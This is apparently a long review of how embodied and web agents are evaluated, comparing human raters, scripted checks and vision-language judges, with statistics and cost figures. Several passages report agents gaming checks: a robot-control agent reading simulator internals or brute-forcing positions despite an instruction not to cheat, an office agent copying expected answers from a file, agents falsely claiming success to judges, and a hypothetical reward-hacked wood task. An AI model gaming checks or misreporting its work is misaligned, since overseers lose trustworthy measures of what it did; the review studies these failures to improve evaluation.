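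An agreement statistic also gives the variance ratio used in the formula for K. With many episodes, Fleiss' kappa is the share of the total variance that lies between episodes, so the ratio of within-episode to between-episode variance is (1 − κ) ÷ κ. If raters are 90% accurate and the agent succeeds half the time, kappa is 0.64, so the ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.64 and its square root is 0.75, as before. A pilot study in which two people rate the same episodes is therefore enough to estimate roughly how many ratings to buy.

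Kappa is difficult to compare between agents, however, because it depends on how often each agent succeeds. Two independent raters who are each 90% accurate will agree on 82% of episodes whether the agent succeeds in half of them or in 5%. But kappa is 0.64 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, because chance agreement is much higher when successes are rare. A low kappa for a weak agent therefore doesn't prove that its raters were careless.

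A high kappa doesn't prove that the verdicts are right either, because raters can share a mistake.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Majority voting treats all raters alike, although some are more accurate than others. Suppose a rater who is 95% accurate votes for success, and two who are 70% accurate vote for failure. The first vote multiplies the odds of success by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The other two each divide the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.3, or by about 5.4 together. Starting from even odds, the odds of success become about 3.5 to 1, so the majority is probably wrong.

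To use such weights, researchers need to know how accurate each rater is. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate this without any known answers. For verdicts of success or failure, it works as follows:

1. Use the share of "success" votes as a first estimate of the probability that each episode succeeded.
2. Estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity, treating those probabilities as if they were correct. Also estimate the agent's overall success rate.
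3. Recalculate the probability for each episode, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method needs at least three raters. Two raters produce four combinations of votes, which give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the success rate. Three raters give seven independent proportions for seven unknowns.

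It can also correct for strictness, because it estimates sensitivity and specificity separately. Suppose five strict raters each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and they vote 3–2 for failure. Strict raters often reject a real success but rarely accept a real failure, so two "success" votes are strong evidence of success. This vote is 2.4 times as likely if the agent succeeded as if it failed. If the agent succeeds in about half of its episodes, the majority is probably wrong. This could matter for SIMA, whose first report encouraged judges to be strict. However, if the official standard is strict, a rater who follows it isn't making a mistake.

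The method's main weakness is its assumption that, for a given true answer, raters make mistakes independently. If four of five raters share a misunderstanding, the method will treat their answer as the truth and give less weight to the rater who is right. It also needs enough ratings from each person, and in its basic form it assumes that a rater is equally accurate on easy and hard episodes. Mixing in reference episodes with known answers, as DeepMind did for the Standardised Test Suite, would protect against the kinds of shared mistakes that those episodes cover.

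### What SIMA's five ratings achieve

Neither SIMA report gives an agreement statistic or explains how the researchers combined the five ratings. *SIMA 2* says only that five independent ratings "improve precision", and Abi Raad and colleagues say that multiple ratings ensure reliable assessments.

The missing rule for combining the five ratings could change the measured success rate a lot. With independent, 90% accurate raters, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would score 18% if the researchers averaged all ratings, 10.7% if they took the majority, and 5.9% if they counted only unanimous successes. If they averaged, the five ratings made the results only slightly more precise, and spreading the same number of ratings over more episodes would probably have been better. Taking the majority would also have removed most of the bias from independent mistakes.

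The developers could publish how many episodes of each task received 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes. Readers could then calculate Fleiss' kappa, find the tasks on which raters disagree, and estimate whether three ratings would have been enough.

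## Do the methods agree on which agent is better, and does training change that?

Researchers often care more about whether a new agent is better than the old one than about its exact success rate. A judge can estimate success rates poorly and still rank the agents correctly.

### When an inaccurate judge ranks correctly

A judge that is equally accurate on two agents narrows the gap between them but usually keeps their order. Suppose a rule never accepts a failed episode but recognises only half of the successes. Agents with true success rates of 40% and 30% would then score 20% and 15%, and it would take about two and a half times as many episodes to distinguish this smaller gap from chance.

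Now suppose the rule recognises 50% of the better agent's successes but 70% of the weaker agent's. This could happen if the developer wrote the rule for only the usual way of doing the task and the better agent often uses another. The better agent now scores 20%, below the weaker agent's 21%.

If a rule never counts a failure as a success, an agent's score is its true success rate times the rule's sensitivity for that agent. The rule ranks the weaker agent higher if its sensitivity for the weaker agent divided by its sensitivity for the stronger one (here 70 ÷ 50 = 1.4) is larger than the stronger agent's true success rate divided by the weaker agent's (40 ÷ 30 = 1.33). If the stronger agent succeeded twice as often, reversing the order would require a sensitivity more than twice as high for the weaker agent. Comparisons between agents with similar success rates are therefore the easiest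 to get wrong. Unequal specificity can also reverse the order, as in the example at the end of the first section.

### Rank correlations in the Playhouse

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* tested how well cheaper methods reproduced the ranking from live human evaluation. The DeepMind researchers compared variants of one imitation-trained agent, such as versions with less training data, a larger network or no vision. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the agents the same way, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

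| Method | Rank correlation with live evaluation | Chance of agreeing on which of two agents is better |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting recorded human actions (log-probability) | 0.46 | 66% |
| Scripted tasks with ground-truth checks | 0.64 | 73% |
| Human ratings of recordings (Standardised Test Suite) | 0.81 | 81% |

The last column is a conversion that assumes normally distributed scores. A coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

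These results date from 2022 and are imprecise. The published significance levels imply that the researchers compared only about 20 agents on the two automatic measures. With so few agents, a measured correlation of 0.64 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.85. Live evaluation is also noisy, and people give weaker agents easier instructions, so even a perfect method would not reach a correlation of 1.

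Part of the advantage of human ratings probably comes from the instructions rather than the raters. The scripted tasks used artificial instructions for a few skills, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. The recordings used instructions that people had given each other, in much the same categories as the live sessions. The lower correlation for scripted tasks therefore doesn't show that their checks were inaccurate. Separating the effect of the instructions from that of the raters would require applying human ratings and programmatic checks to the same episodes.

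The automatic measures were most useful for spotting bad agents early. The researchers found them too noisy to trust for comparing better agents. Many of the good agents had almost the same log-probability, close to the best achievable value, although people could still tell them apart.

### Experts, rules and language models on the same web episodes

The closest comparison on the same episodes comes from agents that use websites. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 episodes from four agents on five benchmarks. The tasks include shopping, posting on a forum, finding facts on the open web and working with office software. Six experts reviewed each episode's screenshots, actions and written reasoning and decided whether the agent had succeeded.

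A second expert judged one agent's episodes on one benchmark and agreed with the first expert 89.3% of the time. If both experts are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each is right about 94% of the time.

The researchers then used 1,106 of the episodes to test each benchmark's official rules and 12 language-model judges against the experts. They report recall (another name for sensitivity) and precision (the share of accepted episodes that truly succeeded). The specificity and balanced accuracy below are calculated from their published figures.

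| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 96% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, reading a text outline of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 87% | 85% |

The rules rejected 44% of the real successes, often over details that didn't matter. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named the right park in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park".

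Rule-based evaluation missed far more successes on some benchmarks than on others. On WorkArena, a set of 18 basic office tasks, it identified 92% of the successes and counted no failures as successes. On WorkArena++, which combines such tasks into longer ones, it identified only 38% of the successes.

The language-model judges had the opposite problem. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the episodes each one accepted were failures. They often treated the agent's account of what it had done as true. In one episode, the agent opened the wrong product page but wrote that it was the item in the second row and second column, as instructed, and the judge accepted that claim. In another, the agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge's explanation still mentioned a purchase. These models are all well out of date, and the next section covers newer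 judges.

These errors changed the comparison between agents:

| Agent | Success rate: experts | Success rate: official rules | Success rate: GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 20.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 16.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 19.5% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 13.3% | 17.5% |

Llama 3.3 can't process images and skipped the benchmark that requires them, so its overall rates are not comparable with the others.

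The experts rated GPT-4o 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, while it scored 3 points lower under the rules. With 300 tasks per agent, a 3-point difference is about one standard error, so the rules did not show that Qwen2.5-VL was better. But both sets of scores came from the same episodes, so luck in how the agents behaved can't explain why GPT-4o's clear lead disappeared under the rules.

The rules missed a larger share of GPT-4o's successes than of Qwen2.5-VL's. On WorkArena++, the experts counted 16 successes for GPT-4o and 12 for Qwen2.5-VL, while the rules accepted 4 and 10 episodes. Across all four agents, four of the episodes the rules accepted on this benchmark were false successes. The rules therefore accepted at most 4 of GPT-4o's 16 successes (25%), but at least 6 of Qwen2.5-VL's 12 (50%). The reason is unclear, but GPT-4o may have worded its answers differently or taken routes that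 the rules did not allow for.

The GPT-4o judge ranked the two agents correctly overall but reduced GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2.5-VL from 9 points to less than 4. Its errors favored Qwen2.5-VL over the agent that ran on the same model as the judge. On two of the five benchmarks, WebArena and WorkArena++, it ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, although the experts had found GPT-4o better. A balanced accuracy of 85% was therefore not enough to rank these two agents reliably on a single benchmark.

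### Web pages and 3D worlds

The exact error rates probably don't carry over to games or robots. On the web, a program can read a page's text directly, without OCR errors, and the final page usually shows the outcome. Many web tasks also end with a written answer, which a strict rule can score wrongly because of its wording.

In a 3D world, the outcome may be off camera or depend on a few centimetres, and an agent can succeed by accident, as with the log. The web rules were mostly too strict, but a check in a 3D world that waits for a pickup message may be too lenient.

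The risk that a rule suits one agent's behaviour better than another's should carry over, but it does not always change the ranking. When Song and colleagues repaired the checks in three robot benchmarks, the policies kept their order. In the manual audit of seven benchmarks, however, some close variants of one policy did swap ranks.

### Progress from SIMA to SIMA 2

For 3D games, the most relevant comparison is between the two SIMA agents. *SIMA 2* reports that the second agent's success rate, averaged over the environments it trained in, is about twice the first agent's on both the human-rated and the automatically judged tasks. The human-rated success rate rose in every environment, and the automatically judged rate rose in nearly all.

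This shows consistent progress on two sets of tasks, but not that people and checks agree about the same episodes. A check could be wrong about many episodes and still register an improvement this large. If a rule never counts a failure as a success and gives one agent twice the score of another, the higher-scoring agent can be worse only if the rule detects its successes at more than twice the rate it detects the other agent's. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the two methods would agree on a small difference, such as one between two training runs of the same agent.

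### What training does to a check

In reinforcement learning, the verdict on whether the agent succeeded is also its reward. As the agent tries different behaviors, training makes the rewarded ones more frequent, including those wrongly judged successful.

In an invented example, an agent that already has some wood is told to "collect wood", and the check counts a pickup message as success. Before training, the agent chops down a tree in 10 of 100 episodes, drops a piece of its own wood and picks it up again in one, and achieves nothing in the other 89.

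Dropping wood is easier than chopping down a tree, so training may reinforce it more. Suppose the trained agent does this in 60 episodes, chops down a tree in 30 and achieves nothing in 10:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 11% | 90% |
| Specificity of the check | 99% | 14% |

The check stayed the same, but its specificity fell because the trained agent fails in a different way that the check can't detect. A check's accuracy on untrained agents may therefore not predict its accuracy on an agent that trained with it. Comparing the two agents with this check is also likely to be unfair, because the check makes far more errors on the trained one.

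### Six scripted rewards

Training against checks can also mislead even when the checks have no loophole. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind researchers trained agents with scripted rewards for six kinds of task in the Playhouse: going somewhere, lifting an object, putting one object next to another, naming colours, counting, and saying whether something exists.

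The agents did well on those tasks but poorly when people rated them on 162 scenarios. These scenarios came from sessions in which players had tried to challenge an agent, with instructions such as building a tower from white objects.

According to the researchers, the agents could not generalise from six kinds of artificial instruction to the variety of things people ask for. The checks may have judged every episode correctly, but a high score on the six tasks no longer indicated broader ability, because the agents had practised those same tasks. The correlation of 0.64 came from agents that had learned by imitation, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for agents trained on the scripted tasks.

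The team also trained an agent with a different reward, which came from a model trained to predict human judgements. The model learned from 5.1 million marks that people had placed in recordings at moments of progress or error. The agent did better than one trained only by imitation on the human-rated scenarios, in live sessions and on all six scripted tasks. Its success rate was about twice as high on the task of putting one object next to another.

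The scripted results are useful evidence here because this agent never received a scripted reward. If it had only learned to score well under the model of human judgement, there would be no obvious reason for its scripted results to improve.

Li and colleagues summarise BIRD, a 2026 study of simulated robots whose policies were trained on reward functions written by a language model. BIRD compared human ratings of task completion with each benchmark's own score. The correlation was 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks, but 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench.

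On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Whether these are false successes depends on the instruction. An odd gait may be fine if the robot was only told to cross the room, but not if it was told to walk like a person.

### Agents that search for a way to pass

An agent can find a loophole without training if it can run the check and try again. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) tested one such system, FAEA. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program to control a simulated robot, ran it, saw whether the check passed, and revised the program until the check passed or the agent gave up. The agent also received the exact positions of the objects.

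On MetaWorld, the agent produced a passing program for each of the 50 tasks, but the researchers counted only 48 as successes. The agent had been instructed not to cheat, but one of the other two programs accessed the simulator's internal state and the other searched exhaustively through possible final positions.

The researchers found these cases by having Claude Code flag suspicious patterns in the records of all successful tasks and then inspecting the flagged records themselves. They did not inspect a sample of the unflagged records, so nobody knows how many similar cases the review missed. A rule that checks only the objects' final positions cannot detect this problem, because those positions may well be correct.

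Retrying also gives a check more chances to be wrong. FAEA needed an average of 2 to 26 attempts per task, depending on the difficulty. Suppose a failed attempt has a 2% chance of passing the check, independently of the others. After 26 failed attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is

1 − 0.98²⁶ ≈ 41%

A policy that fails its single attempt has only a 2% chance of being wrongly marked successful. The same check is therefore much more likely to wrongly mark the agent that can retry as successful, especially on hard tasks.

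Even permitted access to the simulator can make scores incomparable. Li and colleagues report results from Embodied First Exam, a benchmark in which coding agents control simulated robots. These are GPT-6 Astra's success rates with different kinds of access:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
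| Sensors and unlimited resets to saved states | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and resets | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) found a similar effect on a football task and a welding task. An agent with access to the simulator's state earned the full reward on its first attempt at each, while the same agent without access failed to earn it in three attempts. A ranking would therefore be misleading if only one of the agents being compared had access, even if every verdict were correct.

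Agents that do office work on a computer have also found loopholes. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI, describes an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. The agent skipped the analysis and copied the expected answers from a file it found, and its reports passed.

They also tested how easily automatic checks miss a serious error. For 38 tasks, they took a correct document that had received full marks from the task's check and changed its most important number. None of the checks failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it full marks.

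Some benchmarks now restrict the agent's access to the check. Li and colleagues mention one that never tells the agent the check's result and another that grades solutions in a separate environment, where the agent cannot alter the simulator's state. These restrictions make it harder for an agent to tamper with the check or to keep trying until it passes, but they don't help if the rule accepts the wrong outcome.

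### How far to trust SIMA 2's automatic scores

*SIMA 2* also trained its agent against automatic checks. After learning from recordings of people, the agent went through reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a starting state, an instruction and an automatic check called a verification function. The first SIMA agent had no such training, so the comparison on automatically judged tasks could favour the newer agent, particularly if the evaluation used the same rules as the training. The paper's description of the training doesn't make clear whether it did.

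The evaluation starts from saved game states that were not in the training data, so the agent can't succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. Unseen starting states protect less against loopholes, because dropping a log and picking it up again works from almost any state.

The human ratings are better evidence that the improvement is real. If the agent had mainly learned to exploit the checks, its automatic scores should have risen much more than its human-rated ones, but both roughly doubled. Because the two sets of tasks differ, this comparison can't rule out that the automatic scores moderately exaggerate the improvement, or that the agent exploits loopholes in a few tasks.

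Results in unfamiliar games also suggest that the improvement is real. The reinforcement learning did not include ASKA or Minecraft, and SIMA 2 beat the first agent by more than 10 percentage points in each. In Minecraft, the first agent completed 2 of 50 types of task, while SIMA 2 completed 26. The Minecraft result is stronger evidence because its checks use the game's internal state. ASKA's checks use the screen, so habits that satisfy such checks in other games, such as pausing after a message appears, could also help there. Most of the measured improvement is probably real, but the size of the automatic gain is less certain than that of the human-rated one.

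The developers' self-improvement experiment in ASKA needs more caution, because the same Gemini model supplied both the training scores and the scores that showed the improvement. It scored the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on those scored attempts. At first, the agent reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks in a fixed set. By the end, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. The agent could have produced the same result by learning to get higher scores from the Gemini model without getting better at the game.

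The developers also ran a version in which Gemini chose the tasks. They tested that agent differently, by giving it instructions by hand and watching how far it got through the game's sequence of buildings and tools. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This was a demonstration and did not measure a success rate, but whether the agent built a shelter does not depend on Gemini's score.

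## Can a vision-language model replace the human raters?

Most learned judges (trained models that give the verdict) are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Like a human rater, such a model can judge whether an agent followed an instruction that nobody has written a rule for, such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". Its accuracy depends heavily on the task.

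### How a learned judge works

Suppose an agent has to collect wood, and researchers have a one-minute video of the attempt. They send a vision-language model the video, or a sample of its frames, with the instruction and a question such as "Did the agent collect wood?" The model answers yes or no, often after writing out its reasoning, or gives a score.

With 32 evenly spaced frames, the model gets about one frame of the game every two seconds, so it could miss a pickup message that lasts one second. Sending more frames costs more and can make the decisive moment harder to find among irrelevant images.

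Some researchers also give the model a rubric, a written description of what to reward. Without one, they leave it to the model whether a log the agent picked up by accident counts. If the model gives a score, the researchers need a threshold for success.

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) describes an early vision-language judge for embodied agents. The team fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on human verdicts from about 547,000 episodes in DeepMind's simulated Playhouse. The model answered questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" about eight-frame clips, and an episode counted as a success if any of its clips did. Its accuracy was close to chance before fine-tuning. Afterwards, its balanced accuracy was 83.4% on new episodes of familiar tasks, but only 59.3% on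 unfamiliar tasks, such as hitting a candle with a pillow when no training instruction had involved hitting.

### The judge behind SIMA 2's self-improvement

In *SIMA 2*'s self-improvement experiments, the Gemini judge scores each video from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. Its rubric covers task completion and "directedness", which means not doing unnecessary things. An agent that runs over a log while chasing a deer should therefore score lower than one that walks straight to a tree. Because one number combines both qualities, an agent's average score can rise when it takes fewer detours, even if it doesn't complete more tasks.

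The developers wrote the rubric's prompt to make its scores match human preferences on a small set of paired attempts. This tests whether the judge puts attempts in the right order, but not whether 50 is the right pass mark. If the judge added 20 points to every score, its scores would match just as many preferences, but attempts that deserved a 35 would pass. Checking the pass mark requires human verdicts of success or failure.

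In ASKA, this judge supplied both the training signal and the measure of improvement, so the agent may partly have learned what the judge scores highly. The developers also trained an agent in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive 3D worlds, and tested it in natural landscapes. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The gains in new landscapes make it unlikely that the agent had just memorised particular streets. But the same judge scored both settings. If it accepted an agent that merely came to a halt pointing in roughly the right direction, that habit would raise scores in both.

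Wan and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much of such a gain is real. Researchers score the agent before and after training, using both the judge it trained against and a panel of other judges. If the training judge's average score rises by 40 points and the panel's by 10, the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. The panel's judges need different weaknesses from the training judge's, or they will confirm a gain that isn't real. For ASKA, human ratings of the first and last agents would be a good test.

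### How accurate are learned judges on robot videos?

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It uses 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public datasets, 12 recorded with real robots and 2 in simulation. The tasks include moving objects between bins, kitchen chores and assembling small parts. Slightly more than half of the attempts failed.

About three-quarters of these failures happened naturally. In most of the others, somebody made the mistake on purpose or altered the recording of a success. A judge can do well on these artificial failures by recognising how people made them, so natural failures are a better test.

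The verdicts came from the original datasets. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any with wrong or ambiguous labels. They then tested 13 judges:

| Type of judge | Number tested | Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | Best result on contact-heavy assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose vision-language models | 6 | 0.53 to 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Models trained for robot work in general | 2 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.50 |
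| Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures | 5 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.53 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.77, followed by Gemma 4 31B at 0.75. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3 Flash, so the best current judge may well score higher. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.69 overall and 0.54 on assembly, so the later models improved less on assembly than on average.

Accuracy also varied a lot between datasets. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one and 0.60 on two others. Navasardyan and colleagues mention that another team measured 0.89 for GPT-4o on a single source of robot data, 20 points above GPT-4o's FailBench average. Wan and colleagues describe a judge whose accuracy differed by eight points between real recordings and model-generated videos of the same tasks. A published accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing the judge on one's own episodes.

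The judges did best when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. They were close to chance when the outcome depended on physical contact, for example whether a peg was fully in its hole. In one attempt, the robot's gripper never closed on some grapes. One camera angle made the grapes look held, while two others showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and judged the attempt a success. In another attempt, the robot dropped an apple on its way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame. Gemma wrote in its reasoning that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl.

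These examples come from an informal review, mostly of one model's errors, and suggest that the model tends to assume success when the evidence is unclear. Longer reasoning did not prevent such mistakes. Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before a wrong verdict and 1,464 before a right one, though difficult videos may simply lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

If an agent succeeds in 10 of 100 episodes, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.77 accepts about 8 of the successes and 21 of the failures. The measured success rate is 28%, and nearly three-quarters of the accepted episodes are failures. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the measured rate is 18%. A judge with the same balanced accuracy but higher sensitivity and lower specificity would accept even more failures.

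The judge did slightly better when the researchers had a model draw a rectangle around the region that would settle the outcome and showed the judge only that region. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The change corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. On assembly, the score rose from 0.567 to 0.591.

### Does robotics training help?

Navasardyan and colleagues compared each of the five specialised failure detectors with the general model its developers had built it from. Two performed about as well as the general model, and three were 4 to 9 points worse.

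The specialised models can still do well on data like their own. Guardian, for example, scored 0.85 on a dataset from its developers, while the original model scored 0.56. But Guardian averaged 0.60 without its developers' two datasets, and the original model averaged 0.64.

Some published scores also overstated how well the detectors worked. RoboFAC-7B, another detector, had a reported accuracy of about 81%, but 80% of the test episodes were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored 80%. On 60 attempts from the same dataset, half of them successes, the model labeled 58 as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

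The two models trained for general robot work also scored poorly, but the researchers did not compare them with their original models, so we can't tell whether the robotics training caused the low scores.

A vision-language model can learn to judge some tasks that involve contact, at least when it is trained on many labelled examples of the same task. Du and colleagues also fine-tuned Flamingo on about 100,000 episodes in which a real robot arm inserted or removed gears. With unfamiliar objects in the scene, its balanced accuracy was 91% to 96% for insertion and 82% to 85% for removal.

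### Judging long recordings of web agents

An agent that uses websites can produce more than 100 screenshots in one episode. Showing a judge all of them can overload it, while showing only the last can hide a step that the agent missed. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, built a judge called WebJudge to deal with this:

1. A model lists the requirements in the instruction, such as a price limit.
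2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Screenshots with a rating of at least 3 go on to the next step.
3. It gives a verdict based on the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions.

WebJudge doesn't rely on the agent's final message, because these messages often contained false claims. This addresses a weakness of the judges in *AgentRewardBench*, which often accepted the agent's account of what it had done.

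Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on six agents, each attempting 300 tasks on real websites. Using o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of episodes. They also ran three versions of WebJudge on the expert-judged episodes from *AgentRewardBench*. The specificity and balanced accuracy below are calculated from their results and the share of successes in those episodes, about 27%.

| Version | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
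|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 96% | 72% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 91% | 81% |
| WebJudge-7B, with a small fine-tuned model for the second step | 75.7% | 58.0% | 93% | 76% |

All three accepted fewer failures than the earlier GPT-4o judge that read a text outline of the final page, but they also missed more successes. The earlier judge's balanced accuracy of 85% is still the highest. WebJudge with o4-mini is a reasonable choice for selecting training examples, where a false success does more harm than a false failure, but a poor one for estimating a success rate.

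The agreement rate does not show this difference. Most of these episodes are failures, so a judge with the o4-mini version's sensitivity and specificity would agree with the experts on about 83% of the episodes even though it would miss more than half of the successes.

Strictness can also affect a comparison between agents. In the 300-task test, human raters gave the strongest agent, OpenAI's Operator, a success rate of 61.3% and Claude Computer Use 3.7 56.3%. WebJudge with o4-mini gave them 58.3% and 47.3%, which kept the order but widened the gap from 5 percentage points to 11.

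Xue and colleagues report the number of model calls but not the dollar cost. WebJudge needs one call per screenshot and two more for the other steps, so an episode with 100 screenshots takes about 102 calls. WebJudge-7B needs only two calls to a larger model per episode, plus the compute to run the small model itself.

### The case for replacement

A learned judge can be useful without matching a person on every episode, because it can judge many more episodes. Researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real attempts each, which Navasardyan and colleagues note is too few to tell the policies apart with confidence.

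For two agents with true success rates of 40% and 50%, 90% accurate raters measure a gap of 8 points, as before. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.77 would measure 5.4 points. The number of episodes needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the learned judge needs about

(8 ÷ 5.4)² ≈ 2.2

times as many episodes. If episodes are cheap, that could be a good trade. It works only if the judge is about equally accurate on both agents, which is doubtful if one of them fails mainly by dropping objects and the other by not quite inserting them.

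On real robots, a learned judge can also let evaluations run unattended. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that runs day and night with little human involvement. Each policy acts for a fixed time, then a learned classifier judges the final state. Wan and colleagues list it as running unattended for 24 hours. AutoEval's results closely matched those of human-run evaluations and were more reliable than those of earlier simulation-based methods.

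The match was between the results of whole evaluations, and Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the classifier's own accuracy was not tested separately. False successes and false failures could partly cancel out in a policy's average, so the match is better evidence for using the system to compare policies than for trusting any single verdict.

### What more model votes can fix

Averaging several runs of the same model removes only the errors that change from one run to the next. Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge with GPT-4o three times. An agent's success rate had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs, but it differed from the human-rated success rate by an average of 7.8 points. Averaging many runs would leave nearly all of that difference.

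Different models make more varied mistakes. In FailBench, when at least one of two judges was wrong about an attempt, both were wrong in 28% of cases on average. Even so, a majority vote of the three strongest judges scored only 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single model, and cost about three times as much. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 82% of the time, and all three would have been wrong on fewer than 50 attempts instead of 134.

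As with human raters, voting corrects errors made by a single model but not errors the models share, such as assuming success in unclear cases. On assembly tasks, the vote scored 0.55, worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone (0.60).

Researchers could count an episode as a success only if every model classifies it as one. This would reduce false successes but increase false failures. For contact tasks, giving the models better evidence would probably help more than adding models. Four of the FailBench datasets include force or sound recordings, which might reveal whether a part clicked into place, but the judge models received only images and the instruction.

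### Is a learned judge as accurate as one rater?

The best FailBench score of 0.77 is not directly comparable with the balanced accuracy of close to 90% that DeepMind measured for its raters. DeepMind's raters judged episodes in a simulated house, and FailBench has no human ratings of its robot videos. Some FailBench labels come from people who were operating the robot or standing nearby, and who may have seen more than the camera did. A person who had only the video might also struggle to tell whether a peg was fully inserted.

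Du and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, because people and the judge worked on the same kind of Playhouse episodes. They report human balanced accuracy of around 88%, compared with the judge's 83.4% on tasks it had trained on and 59.3% on new instructions. The judge was therefore nearly as good as one rater on familiar tasks, but could not replace one on new instructions. Flamingo is long out of date, so a current model might generalise much better.

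The strongest evidence for replacing raters comes from agents that use computers. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents a judge, the Universal Verifier, that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. If the judge and the people all make mistakes independently, the judge is about as accurate as one person. The Universal Verifier's rate of false successes was close to zero, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge. Giving the older judges the same underlying model improved them only modestly, so most of the gain came from the judge's design.

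In computer-use tasks, screenshots usually show the outcome. The same is true of some game instructions, such as "open the exosuit menu", and a well-designed judge could probably replace human raters on those. Telling whether a connector has attached to a block or is only resting on it is closer to the robot assembly tasks, on which no FailBench judge scored above 0.60.

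## What does each method cost, and how can they be combined?

A cheap evaluation method can be useful even if it can't replace human raters, because researchers can combine it with a small number of human ratings. Whether this is worthwhile depends on two kinds of cost. Fixed costs, such as writing an automated check, stay the same however many episodes are evaluated. Per-episode costs, such as running the game and paying raters, add up with each episode.

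Published cost figures are incomplete. Neither SIMA report gives the hours or money spent on any of its three methods, although *SIMA 2* states that human rating costs more than either kind of automatic check. The best figures for writing checks come from benchmarks for agents that use ordinary computer software, and the best for human rating come from Minecraft research.

### Fixed costs

A ground-truth check needs an environment that exposes its state. This takes little work if a suitable simulator already exists, but building one can be a large project. *Habitat 2.0* (2021), a simulator for household robots, started from static 3D scans of real apartments. Professional 3D artists spent more than 900 hours rebuilding the rooms with movable objects and working drawers. Researchers also train robots in these rooms, so not all of that time should be counted as evaluation work.

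Someone then has to write the checks. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop software, checks the files and windows that the agent leaves behind. For each task, preparing the starting state took about one hour, and writing and examining the check took about two. Including the time to find tasks and double-check everything, the work took nine students about 1,800 hours in total.

*AgentSynth* (2025) compares the labour behind several such benchmarks, including *OSWorld* and TheAgentCompany, a set of office tasks. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers computers, phones and the web, reports its own labour hours.

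| Benchmark | Tasks | Person-hours | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld*, including 43 Windows versions of its tasks | 412 | 1,800 | 4.4 |
| *OS-Omni* | 300 | 2,800 | 9.3 |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 3,000 | 17.1 |

These totals include inventing the tasks and preparing the files, so the checks alone took less time. A check for a 3D game could be quicker to write if it only has to find a pickup message, or slower if it depends on contact and distance. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that scripted tasks in the Playhouse took significant effort and needed continuous refinement, but doesn't give the number of hours. The researchers also couldn't know which tasks would track human judgement until they had built them.

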